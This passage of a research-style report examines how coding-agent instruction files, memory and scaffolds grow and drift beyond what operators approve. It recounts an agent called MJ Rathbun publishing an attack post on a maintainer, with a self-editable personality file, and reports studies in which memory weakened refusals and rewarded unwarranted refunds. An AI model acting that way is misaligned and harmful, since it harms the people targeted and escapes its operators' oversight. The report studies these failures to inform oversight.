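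In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested whether features that a reviewer might look at in a context file affect how often an agent follows it. The file included a rule too simple to misunderstand, which required Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with a fixed comment. Over 1,650 sessions, McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule, the number of instruction files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule. Without a context file, the agents never wrote the comment. With one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 60% to 68% of functions in the main comparisons, and none of the four features made a detectable difference.

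The result for contradictions is the most surprising. In those sessions, a second file told the agent not to put such comments inside functions. Compliance was 64.1% with the contradiction and 63.7% without it. A reviewer would probably have marked the conflict as a serious fault and expected fixing it to change the agent's behavior. McMillan tested only one contradiction and one trivial rule, so other conflicts may well matter more. The study could also have missed effects of up to about six points from the rule's position or the number of files.

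The task made a much larger difference. Agents followed the rule in 84% of functions when they built a button component and in 45% when they reorganised a sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. In a task to build an analytics page, agents marked 98% of the component-file functions that were among the first three functions of the session, but only 14% of those from the sixteenth on. McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, so other researchers need to replicate it. The instruction stayed the same throughout, so nobody could have predicted these differences by reading it.

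Suppose the refund shop adds a rule to check for a signature before refunding a lost parcel. The manager can expect the agent to check more often, but can't tell from the rule whether it will check in six cases out of ten or nine, or whether it will still be checking at the end of a long conversation.

The effect of a limit is easier to predict when code enforces it than when a prompt states it. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares two similar loops in which one agent writes software and another reviews it. One loop enforced its limits in code, and its agents stayed within them. The other stated its limits only in prompts, and one writing phase ran for 67 iterations despite a limit of 30. But much of the code in a large scaffold acts less directly, by changing what the model reads, and its effects can be as hard to predict as a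 prompt's.

### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, measured how such changes add up. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, with the same model on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each release attempted each task twice, for a total of 3,500 runs.

The first nine releases used an average of about 391,000 tokens (the word fragments models process) per task, and the latest used almost 668,000, a rise of over 70%. The share of tasks solved varied between 23% and 39% with no significant trend, and one of the earliest releases had the best result. A 50-task test could be too small to detect a slight improvement, but the rise in token use is clear. One likely cause is that the starting prompt grew by about 8% and the agent took 18% more turns. These increases compound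 because each turn resends the whole conversation.

Qwen Code's source is public, and its developers could read every change before merging it. Even so, version 0.1.5 unexpectedly used 52% more tokens than version 0.1.4, released a day earlier, while solving the same 26% of tasks. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the increase to two changes. One, titled "Simplify and Improve Search Tools", rewrote the tools that the agent uses to search a project, and the other changed how tool results appear to the model. Both passed every automated test because the tests checked whether the code worked, not how the agent behaved. The researchers identified the two changes by reading the code afterwards and did not run each one separately, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

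The length of a change did not reliably predict its effect either. The largest gain between consecutive releases, from 27% to 34% of tasks solved, came with a release that included a five-line change to the model's default sampling settings. The researchers think this change may have helped, although seven extra successes in 100 runs could also be due to chance. In another release, token use fell by 26%, probably because of a fix to the code that shortens long conversations.

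Most coding agents update themselves or press their users to update, and users who notice worse results usually blame the model. The study is a useful baseline for self-revision because it looked at ordinary software development. Engineers working in the open, on code they could read, did not foresee how their changes would affect the agent, and it will be no easier to foresee the effects of a proposer's edits by reading them.

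### When readable text works for hidden reasons

A forecast that is accurate for one agent may not hold for another. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), the same scaffold came out 8 to 9 points behind in comparisons using one model and 14 points ahead with another. An operator who switches models therefore can't rely on the scaffold's earlier results.

The effect can also depend on how a task is worded or laid out. *Bad Genius* (2026) changed the presentation of software repair tasks without invalidating the correct solutions. One scaffold that a model had evolved beat its starting version by 8% on the original tasks but fell 8% behind it on the altered ones. Another kept a 10% lead on both. *Bad Genius* found this difference by running the scaffolds. Because it changed several aspects of the presentation at once, the result doesn't identify which cue the first scaffold relied on.

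Edits that each pass a system's checks can also work badly together. This happened to a self-revising system in *HarnessX* (2026), and nobody noticed until its score fell from a peak of 63.6% to 50.9%. Reading the text can help people explain such failures afterwards, as it helped Kim and colleagues with the faulty rule in their text classifier.

In all these cases, people could at least understand the individual sentences and lines of code, but a search that selects only for scores does not guarantee this. Some early methods for optimising prompts swapped individual words or word fragments and kept whatever scored best. They often produced ungrammatical strings that worked, though nobody could say why. Today's proposers are language models that write ordinary prose and code, so such gibberish is less likely in a scaffold.

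A sensible instruction can help for reasons unrelated to its content. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites an experiment in which rules picked at random helped coding agents about as much as rules people had selected. Only explicit prohibitions helped on their own. If this result holds more widely, an operator who sees an improvement after adding a carefully chosen rule may be wrong to credit the rule's content. Direct evidence on machine-written scaffolds is scarce, but the same paper cites an ablation in which most of one system's gains came from tools, control code and memory, not from edits to the system prompt.

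There is even less evidence that agents' notes turn into private shorthand. It could happen, because shorter notes leave more room for the task, and the same model often writes and reads them, so abbreviations that no person understands need not lower the score. But the proposers' notes in Meta-Harness and in Xu's experiments stayed readable. No study seems to have tracked an agent's notes over months of use and tested whether people could still understand them. The clearest example of unreadable text is still Codex's encrypted item, which OpenAI's engineers added on purpose.

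### What an operator learns by reading

Of the three kinds of understanding, reading helps most with knowing what is in force, but the operator must also know how the software loads its files. In Claude Code, a short header can restrict a rule to certain files. According to Soldani, the rule loads in every session if the software cannot parse the header, and the software ignores a misspelled field name without reporting an error. Some long files load only when the agent needs them, and then the model may receive just the beginning and a note to read the rest. An operator who has the files and a log of what the software loaded can tell what is in force, except for anything encrypted or hidden by the vendor.

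An operator who reads the scaffolding can only predict what each part does. The prediction is often accurate for a simple limit in code, and for the direction in which a concrete new rule will change the agent's behavior. To learn how strong a part's effect is, what it costs and what else it changes, the operator needs to run the agent with and without it (an ablation), and to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

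Readers can tell why a part is there only if someone wrote the reason down, and a written reason may rest on a mistake, as with GPT-5.6 Sol's rule that ended tasks after a message. Maintainers may also leave out a detail that a later reader needs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues examined the titles of almost 7,000 skill revisions and found that only 0.4% named a model version. Some instructions exist only to correct one model's habits, and when the refund shop replaces that model, its staff may be unable to tell which instructions they can delete.

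## Why do instructions pile up after everyone has forgotten the reason for them?

When the shop's staff can't tell whether an instruction still matters, the safest choice is to leave it in. Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* that context files grow without limit because their editors keep making this sensible choice. Chakrabarti calls this growth "catastrophic remembering", named after catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

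### Why deleting costs more than adding

Suppose the shop's context file contains these two lines, which different people added months apart:

- Never tell anyone another customer's address.
- Leave delivery addresses out of replies.

An employee who wants a shorter file removes the first line and runs the agent on some old complaints. Nothing changes, because the second line still keeps addresses out of the replies. They put the first line back, remove the second, and again see no change. Each line looks unnecessary, so they delete both. A week later, the agent gives a buyer's home address to the person who received the gift.

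To rule out every such overlap, the shop would have to test every combination of lines kept and lines removed. Each extra line doubles the number of combinations. Two lines give 4, ten give 1,024, and 39, the median number of instructions in the files Chakrabarti studied, give about 550 billion. Agents also behave differently from run to run, so each combination would need several runs. Adding a line takes one step, and writing down the reason for it takes one more. If the staff knew that the first line was added after a complaint about a gift, they could test that one case.

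The exponential figure overstates the difficulty of deleting safely, because it applies to finding the smallest file that works equally well. Staff who remove one line at a time, testing after each removal, need only about one round of tests per line. In the example, they would delete the first line, find that the agent now needs the second, and keep it. But this works only if the tests include the situation each line was written for. The old complaints may not include a case involving a gift, and staff who don't know why the line is there have no reason to add one.

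### How forgetting makes a file grow

Chakrabarti turns this into a model of a file's length, with age measured in commits, or saved changes to the file. In the model, people delete an instruction only if they can still recover the reason for it and they find that the agent no longer needs it. In its simplest form, the chance that someone deletes an instruction at age a is

h(a) = s × e^(−ba)

s is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary, b is the rate of forgetting, and e^(−ba) is the chance that the reason is still recoverable at age a. If people never forgot, h would stay the same at every age. People would eventually delete every unnecessary instruction, and the file would settle at a length where deletions balanced additions. With forgetting, h shrinks by the same proportion at every commit. The chances of deletion add up to a finite total, so a fixed share of instructions survives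 forever and the file grows linearly.

From public repositories, Chakrabarti estimates that b is 0.222 and s is 0.072. The chance of recovering a reason therefore halves every 3.1 commits (ln 2 ÷ 0.222). An instruction has a 5.8% chance of deletion one commit after it arrives, 0.8% after ten, and less than 0.1% after twenty. The chances of survival at each age multiply to 74.5%, which is the share of instructions that are never deleted. If the shop adds six instructions per commit, about 4.5 stay permanently. After 100 commits the file holds roughly 450 instructions, even if the agent's job has not changed.

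Real files seldom get that long, because the 74.5% leaves out the occasions when someone throws away most of a file at once.

### Growth and rewrites in public repositories

Chakrabarti tracked 247,694 instructions through the history of 1,867 repositories from a list by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues. The number of instructions in a file rose by 226% on average over its lifetime. Much of this average comes from files that grew enormously. The median file grew by only about 19%, and 27% of the repositories with more than one version lost instructions. Many files hardly change. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) found only one recorded modification for 40.4% of the files they analysed.

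Wholesale rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least three-quarters of a file's instructions, accounted for 67.2% of the instructions that disappeared. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and almost a third of rewrites left the file empty. In 52 files with long enough histories, the number of instructions grew by 2.8% per commit before the first rewrite. The rewrite cut it by 73.1%, after which it grew by 4.8% per commit. Some of this growth restored instructions that people had just deleted. In 60% of the cases where a new instruction restated an old one, the old one had disappeared in a rewrite. Teams may not have learned which instructions mattered until the agent repeated an old mistake.

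The field data don't support the stronger account in Chakrabarti's abstract, which describes prompts that grow until agents stop working. Of about a thousand rewrite-commit titles, 5% mentioned that the file was too long, and none mentioned that it had stopped working.

Only 0.9% of the instructions contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that", though the share that gave a reason is probably higher, since a keyword count misses reasons in other wording. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) used language models to classify instructions from popular repositories and found that 74.0% gave no reason. Few of the reasons in the rest would help someone decide whether to delete a line, because only 10.8% of repositories cited an incident or other evidence anywhere. In Chakrabarti's data, people rewrote files with recorded reasons a third less often than other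 files of similar size and age, but this may be because careful teams are more likely to record reasons and less likely to need a rewrite.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

The main evidence for forgetting is that people become less likely to delete an instruction as it ages. If instructions mostly went out of date, or projects moved on to other concerns, the chance of deletion would rise with age. Authors also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people did, which fits the idea that they remember their reasons better.

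Badly written instructions may disappear early and leave the better ones behind, which would make deletion less likely with age even if nobody forgot anything. Chakrabarti fitted a statistical model of such differences between instructions, and in the main analysis it matched the data much worse than the forgetting curve did. Combining the repositories a second way made the gap much smaller, with a fit of 0.54 for this model and 0.66 for the forgetting curve, where 1 is perfect.

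The number of deletions rose as files grew, although less than in proportion to their length. If people spent a fixed amount of effort on deletion, they would cover a smaller share of a longer file, but the number of deletions would stay constant. Age also still made a difference when Chakrabarti compared files of similar size.

The data could also mean that people were still drafting. Someone who has just written a rule may try it for a few commits and then drop it. New instructions would then be more likely to disappear, and the person deleting a line would most often be its author.

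### Why developers add rules

In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,540 changes to the rules that developers write for AI coding editors. They could determine the reason for only 511 from the commit message and the other files in the commit. Of these, 29.35% extended the rules to new parts of the project or new features of the editor, and 26.22% gave the agent background knowledge. Only 6.26% corrected a mistake by the agent, and just nine changes removed a rule because it was obsolete or redundant.

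Yet 77 of the 99 developers in the accompanying survey said they change rules to correct the agent's errors. Cai and colleagues suggest that errors are frustrating and therefore easier to remember. Their method may also have missed many corrections. If a commit adds both a folder and a rule about that folder, the reason for the rule is clear, but a mistake in a private conversation with an agent leaves no trace in the repository unless the developer describes it. Many corrections may therefore be among the 1,029 changes without a known reason. A later editor would also find the reasons for these rules the hardest to recover.

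Developers who corrected a mistake usually added a rule instead of improving an old one, as in 22 of the 32 corrections that Cai and colleagues could identify. The researchers' counts imply that they found a reason for 9% of deletions, against 39% of other changes. Developers rarely changed security rules, but 13 of the 21 changes they made were deletions. The researchers think that developers gave up on vague security advice and relied on automated checks instead. A person who takes over such a project can't tell from the file whether that happened or whether someone removed a protection by mistake.

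### Comments for the next editor

Programmers record their reasons in comments, which the next programmer can read and the computer ignores. Chakrabarti tested whether comments would also keep an agent's instructions from piling up.

The tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark whose requests include requirements that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing exactly four paragraphs. Chakrabarti hid these requirements and had one model maintain a list of instructions for another, the working agent. In each round, the working agent answered a vaguely worded request, and a program checked two of the hidden requirements. The maintaining model received only the kind of failure, for example that the word count was off. It could add or delete instructions, but it started every round with no memory of earlier rounds.

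In the main condition, the maintaining model attached a comment to each instruction. The comment recorded the failure that prompted the instruction, the model's guess at the hidden requirement, the result that would disprove that guess, and the guesses the model had already ruled out. The software removed the comments before passing the instructions to the working agent.

The table shows how much longer each list was than the benchmark's own list of instructions. A list of six instructions has an excess of 200% if the benchmark uses two. The 15-round figures use a slightly stricter baseline, which leaves out instructions the agent turned out not to need.

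| What the maintaining model could read | Excess after 51 rounds | Excess after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No comments | +211.3% | +56.0% |
| Generic comments from a fixed pool | +147.9% | not tested |
| No comments, although it wrote them | not tested | +35.9% |
| Comments from unrelated tasks | not tested | −0.2% |
| Comments on its own instructions | +1.4% | +12.7% |

The unrelated comments complicate the 51-round result. They kept the list as short as relevant comments did, so a short list doesn't prove that the maintaining model used the reasons. But the share of hidden requirements met was 5.1 percentage points lower with unrelated comments, so the model had probably lost useful instructions along with unnecessary ones. Writing comments without reading them later gave a little under half the benefit, perhaps because the model had to think harder before it added anything.

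The format of the comments mattered a great deal. In a separate 15-round test, free-form notes left an excess of 83.6%, almost the same as the 84.1% without comments, while structured comments brought it to −6.0%. Omitting either the ruled-out guesses or the record of later results seemed to do some harm, although chance could explain the differences. When the working agent could see the comments too, the lists grew longer and the agent did not meet more requirements. Chakrabarti chose the final format after five others had failed on similar tasks, so it may do less well on other kinds of task. Two of those five had produced short lists partly by deleting everything, in 14% and 18% of cases.

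Comments also did little to help the maintaining model discover the requirements. After 51 rounds, the agent met 44.0% of them with or without comments, compared with 85.6% when it had the benchmark's own instructions and 22.2% with no instructions. A list three times as long as necessary therefore did no measurable harm to the agent's work. McMillan similarly found that the length of a context file had no effect. If surplus instructions don't make an agent noticeably worse, its operator has little reason to remove them, even as it becomes harder to know what each one does.

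Chakrabarti varied the model that maintained the instructions, kept the working agent the same, and found that stronger models left more excess. Without comments, the lists after 15 rounds were 68% longer than the benchmark's with Claude Haiku 4.5, 207% longer with Sonnet 5 and 572% longer with Opus 5. Comments lowered these figures to about −3%, 18% and 221%. Opus 5 gained the most from comments, and the agent using its lists met 8.3 points more of the requirements, but those lists were still more than three times as long as the benchmark's. These results come from one run per condition, with 64 tasks. They give operators little reason to expect that better models will tidy their instructions without help.

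### Tests closer to real work

Chakrabarti repeated the experiment with real users' requests and with coding conventions, using a language model to judge the answers over six rounds. The comparison also included two existing methods for maintaining an agent's notes. ACE adds lessons one by one and removes duplicates, while Dynamic Cheatsheet revises the whole list each round.

| Method | Excess, users' requests | Excess, coding conventions |
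|---|---|---|
| No comments | +38.5% | +1.7% |
| ACE-style | +95.7% | +29.9% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | +305.7% | +101.0% |
| Comments | +14.5% | −32.7% |

With comments, the agent met 47.8% of the requirements in users' requests and 35.7% of the coding conventions. No other method did clearly better on either. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two existing methods, because their designers meant them to store optional advice, and Chakrabarti adapted them to write binding rules.

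The last test used 11 real context files as they stood just before a wholesale rewrite. One model read each repository's history and reconstructed a reason for every instruction, then another model pruned the file, removing 17.1% of the instructions when given the reasons and 6.0% when not. Chakrabarti then gave an agent 37 later tasks from the same repositories and checked how many of the applicable instructions it followed. The agent followed 44.2% with the file pruned using reasons, 37.6% with the file pruned without them, 37.5% with the repositories' own rewrites, and 42.1% with the original file. Pruning with reasons therefore beat leaving the file alone by only about two points. The test suggests that a repository's history can preserve reasons that are missing from the file.

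A recorded reason can still be wrong or out of date. Chakrabarti recommends that a person approve deletions and that automated pruning leave safety-relevant instructions alone.

In Claude Code, comments in a context file can already record the reason for each instruction. Claude Code strips these comments out when it loads the file, but according to Anthropic, they remain visible when the agent opens the file with its reading tool. An agent that opens the file before editing it can therefore see why earlier editors added each line, if they wrote it down.

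### Is this just ordinary software ageing?

People were forgetting their own reasons long before anyone used AI agents. Chakrabarti cites a 2006 study by LaToza and colleagues in which developers' most serious problem was working out why code was written as it was. Programmers also let comments become outdated as the code changes. Organisations accumulate rules in a similar way, although a 1998 study by Schulz found that they create new rules more slowly as the existing ones become denser. Context files showed no such slowdown after a rewrite.

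Much of the growth in context files is probably ordinary ageing. Chakrabarti's comment experiment can't show that models are worse than people at maintaining context files, because it compared models with notes to models without them. But the problem could be worse when models do the editing, because a person who added a rule last week usually remembers why, whereas a model in a new session has only what the scaffold has kept for it. In Chakrabarti's model, that amounts to a very high rate of forgetting.

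Advisory text is also harder to clean up than code. Ordinary programming tools can find a function that nothing calls, but no tool can detect that a sensible-looking rule has outlived its purpose. Claude Code has an audit command that can catch some outdated lines by looking for instructions written for older models, missing files and contradictions. This is useful because *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents may follow an outdated file even when it conflicts with the existing code. But the command's checks don't cover rules that are merely unnecessary.

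Models may also be less likely than people to delete. Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, replayed the histories of nine human projects that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. At every stage they asked three AI agents to make the next changes, then compared these with what people had done. People were 8 to 86 times as likely to remove a definition as the agents were. People also added more definitions, but they removed about one for every two they added, whereas the agents built on Gemini, Claude and GPT removed one for every 3, 11 and 36, respectively.

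This is only an analogy for scaffolds, because a proof is not a list of instructions and the human collaborators had long-term plans that the agents had to guess at. An agent asked to tidy a file might delete far more. But an operator who asks only for improvements, as in most automated searches, should not count on the agent to remove what is no longer needed.

### How much of the text did models write?

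Chakrabarti's data can't show whether instructions written by models last longer than those written by people. To protect privacy, the study recorded authorship only as a count of different editors, so it measures growth in files that both people and models may have edited.

Other studies suggest that models write a substantial part of these files. Zarzycki found an AI agent's signature on 24.5% of 106,279 commits that changed context files. A signature does not show which lines the agent wrote, and the true share of AI-assisted commits is higher because some tools add no signature and some projects forbid them. In Cai and colleagues' survey, 71.72% of developers said they generate rules with AI and then refine them. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) examined plugins, which package skills, hooks and other additions to Claude Code, and found that an AI agent had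 co-authored 35.5% of commits overall but only 16.2% of those that undid an earlier change.

People seem to remove little of what agents write, at least in ordinary software documentation. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) examined 119 documentation files that agents had added to. In 41 of them, people deleted nothing afterwards. In files where the agents' additions outnumbered people's deletions, an average of 86.8% of the added lines remained. The lines may have stayed because they were good, or because nobody had checked them closely. A later editor who finds one of these lines can't ask its author why it is there, because a model wrote it in a session that has ended.

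## How does a scaffold drift from what its operators approved?

People can still find a line in a context file even if nobody can explain it. The refund agent's memory note about missing parcels was harder to notice because it changed how the agent worked without changing the policy file. This problem is called configuration drift, a term from server administrators, whose remedies work less well on a system that can edit its own instructions.

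### From servers to agents

*Configuration Drift* (Morris, 2012) describes how servers that start out identical come to differ as people patch them by hand and install updates. *Models for server updates* gives the example of a dozen web servers, only a few of which get an extra plug-in or a quick repair. Automated updates then become unreliable, so the team is afraid to run them and the differences remain.

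Administrators can have a tool reapply a central specification at regular intervals, which reverses changes made on the machine itself. They can also frequently replace servers with new ones built from a clean template. But according to *Configuration Synchronization* (2013), the specification usually covers only a small part of each server, because every extra item takes work to write and test. Tools at the time also removed an unwanted file only if someone had listed it.

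Both remedies assume that people control the specification and that any other change is a mistake. An agent that can edit its own context file changes the specification, so a tool that reapplied the file every night would reapply the agent's edit too. The shop could keep an approved copy where the agent can't write and restore that instead, but it would lose the agent's useful edits as well as the harmful ones. Operators turn memory on because they want the agent to learn from experience, so there is no approved version of next month's notes to restore. Two copies of the refund agent that start with the same files will also diverge if they serve different customers.

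Operators can lose track of an agent even when nobody has changed the approved files. The shop's written policy no longer matches the rewritten hook, and the agent learned from the note about missing parcels, which was accurate, to make refunds that nobody wanted. Drift can mean that the running configuration differs from the approved one, that a description no longer matches its code, or that an agent learns behaviour its operator didn't intend.

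### A personality file with an invitation to edit it

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the submission. The project requires a human in the loop for new code, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. Shambaugh investigated the case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog.

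The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for agents that work largely unattended. OpenClaw keeps an agent's character in a file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. Both the operator and the agent can edit the file. The default version includes the line "This file is yours to evolve" (quoted by Shambaugh in a post reprinted by the AI Incident Database, 2026). Rathbun's version kept that line and also included an instruction to tell the user about any change.

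The operator later came forward anonymously and described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find projects, submit code, answer comments and write a blog, so they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. They switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Their own messages were mostly five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment, they usually told it to respond without asking them. By their account, they did not order the attack or read it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to be more professional, and left it running for six days after the post appeared.

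They also published the agent's SOUL.md. The default file describes the agent as "becoming someone", while Rathbun's had "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" Other lines instructed it to have strong opinions, push back against people or AIs who tried to intimidate it, and support free speech. The operator did not know when two of these, headed "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", were added or changed. Comparing the file with the default shows that someone or something altered the text, but not who did it or when.

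Shambaugh considered several explanations and gave rough odds. They are one person's judgement, and that person was the target of the attack.

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence that Shambaugh cites for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone, with a personality file that the operator had written | 75%, together with the next row | Misspellings and a human voice in several lines; the operator's interest in playing down their own part |
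| The agent acted alone, with a personality file that it had changed through its own edits | See above | The invitation to edit; many lines in a typical AI style; very light supervision |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | An anonymous operator whose statement nobody can check; the operator could message the agent throughout |
| A person wrote the attack and posed as an agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind; one study's estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents |

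The agent's working hours support the view that it acted alone. In an earlier post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh used the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts Matplotlib's code, to work out that it had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. These hours don't show who wrote the personality file, however. Shambaugh suspects that the operator supplied several lines and the agent added or changed others. A person probably typed the line on free speech, because it refers to the "1st ammendment" and language models rarely misspell common words, but there is no similar clue to who wrote "Don't stand down".

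Nobody can now check any of this, and the statement and the file could both be invented. The agent had posted a matching copy of the file on its own blog, but without the last several lines. The only public record of its actions is on GitHub. Shambaugh had publicly asked for the history of SOUL.md, but the operator instead deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, which made its internal files unrecoverable, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*.

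The case is therefore weak evidence that an agent can become hostile by rewriting itself, but better evidence that an operator can lose track of even a short file. By leaving the invitation to edit in place, the operator had in effect approved every later edit without seeing any of them. The only safeguard was the instruction to tell the user about changes, which nothing enforced and which was in the file the agent could edit. A saved copy of each version would at least have shown when the two lines appeared.

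Even an operator who knew the file's full text might not have prevented the attack. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks for getting around a model's safety training, and it included instructions not to be obnoxious or leak private information. After reading every line, an operator could reasonably have expected a blunt programming assistant.

### When the file does not match the code

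The SOUL.md file described a character, which nobody can check against anything, but most context files also make claims about software, some of which a program can check. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects, looking at statements about where files and folders are and rules about which parts of a program may use others.

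The files contained 41,090 statements about locations. A program could not find 5.3% of the paths they gave, but many of the missing paths were examples or build outputs, not errors. In a random sample of the missing paths, the researchers found that 42% were real errors, which puts the overall error rate at about 2.2%. The same method gave 3.5% for the projects' README files, which describe a project to human readers (12.2% of paths were missing, and 29% of those were real errors). Ghimire and Damian treat the two rates as similar because the gap narrows among projects that have both kinds of file.

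About 44% of the real errors came from paths that had existed when someone wrote the line but had since disappeared. The rest were wrong from the start. Some named folders from a planned layout that nobody built, and others named files that seem to have been invented. When a path disappeared, someone removed or corrected the line in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The unfixed lines had been wrong for a median of 59 days at the time of the study. The researchers could follow a typical claim for less than two months, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate a file will be after several years.

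These results are fairly good news about self-revision. About a quarter of the files showed visible signs of an AI agent in their first commit, and those files had about the same share of missing paths as the others (4.9% against 5.5%). Ghimire and Damian suggest that agents may even help keep paths accurate, because an agent fails visibly when it looks for a folder that isn't there, and it can correct the file while it changes the code.

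The rules were much less accurate. Ghimire and Damian found 184 testable rules, such as a rule that one package must never import code from another. They used a language model to turn each rule into a form that a program could check, reviewed every result by hand, and ran a program that read the code's import statements. The code already broke 33 of the 184 rules on the day they were written. The true number is probably higher, because the program missed a violation in five of 40 rules that it had passed. Only four rules held at first and seemed to break later.

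In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. One project told agents not to import a data-handling package in its business code, which already imported it in 107 places. Another banned a library of interface components and explained that the team was removing it. Its forbidden imports fell from 132 when the rule appeared to 74 at the time of the study. Such a rule describes the software that the team wants, but only some context files make this clear. A new colleague who noticed the contradiction would ask someone, while an agent usually has no way to tell whether the team prefers the rule or the existing code.

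It is too early to say whether agents make this worse. Of the commits with a trace of an agent, 0.29% broke a rule, compared with 0.16% of other commits, but the comparison is based on only 14 violations, so chance could explain the difference.

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran a tool that finds outdated references in READMEs on the context files of 356 repositories. In 23.0% of the repositories, at least one context file mentioned a function, file or other item that was in the code when the context file first appeared but was no longer there. The affected repositories typically had just one such reference, and only 1.27% of the references across all repositories were outdated. One of the researchers checked 50 of the flagged references by hand and found that 32 were actually outdated. The tool also misses references added after a context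 file's first version. Treude and Baltes take the 23.0% as a sign that such tools can detect the problem, not as a precise measure of how common it is. Although that figure makes the problem look much bigger than in the earlier study, the two studies agree reasonably well that most references are correct but many projects have at least one that is not.

One wrong line can matter a great deal if it concerns something the agent does often. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* tested Claude Code and Codex on 40 small Python projects in which the context file specified one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file might specify Python's print command for progress messages when the code used a logging system. When the agents added a feature to each project, they followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict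 in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict, and in 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote working code to match the outdated file. The projects' own tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

The paper attributes this to how the scaffold delivers the two sources. The context file reaches the model as an instruction, and the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a command hidden in a web page cannot take over the agent. The researchers added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to give existing code precedence over documentation and to report any conflicts. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped.

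That sentence would do harm in the project that is removing its interface library, because the team wants to get rid of the existing code there. The experiment covered only files that had fallen behind the code. For rules that the code does not yet follow, Ghimire and Damian recommend stating the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. The rule's writer has to do this, because neither the agent nor a later reader can tell from "do not import this library" whether the team has finished removing it, has just started, or has given up.

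Automatic warnings can help with outdated files. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which outdated documents led agents at least twice to write code that conflicted with a recent reorganisation. A script now runs at the start of each session and warns the agent if code has changed but the document describing it has not. The script cannot determine whether the document is wrong, and it would not detect a rule that was false from the beginning.

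### Lessons that nobody meant to teach

An agent can also drift even when every file is accurate and people have approved every mechanism. Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for cases where an agent changes itself during ordinary work and the result is harmful, even though nobody attacked the agent. In their tests with misleading customer-service histories, described earlier, none of the models behaved unsafely on the same cases when they had no memory.

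In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent real software problems from SWE-bench Verified. Over three rounds, the agent summarised its own attempts into strategies for later use. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without the strategies in its prompt. The underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, was the same both times. Adding the strategies lowered the agent's refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%.

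The strategies came from ordinary bug-fixing, so a person who approved them one by one would probably have seen only programming advice. The experiment does not show which part of the advice weakened the refusals, or whether its content mattered. It compared an empty memory with a full one, so any long text about getting code to work might have had the same effect.

Such a change can also come suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with another model, Qwen2.5-72B, and gave the agent the same kind of safety test every ten rounds. The results stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. It then treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings. A shop that tested its agent before launch and again after 50 conversations would have found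 nothing wrong. This was a single simulation with ten test questions at each step, so it shows that one event can cause such a change but not how often this happens.

Tools that an agent writes for itself can carry a mistake from one task to the next. One study gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could write and keep a tool for it. The second was similar but risky, such as unpacking an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. In about half of these cases, the tool had a security flaw. In the others, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a necessary check.

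In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that searched customer records for personal details, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical records, where the list missed ages and postcodes that could identify a patient. The code was correct for its original purpose, so a reviewer at the time would have had no reason to object. However, the 65.5% does not measure drift itself, because the main results include no comparison with agents that wrote a fresh tool for every task, and some of those agents would have made the same mistakes.

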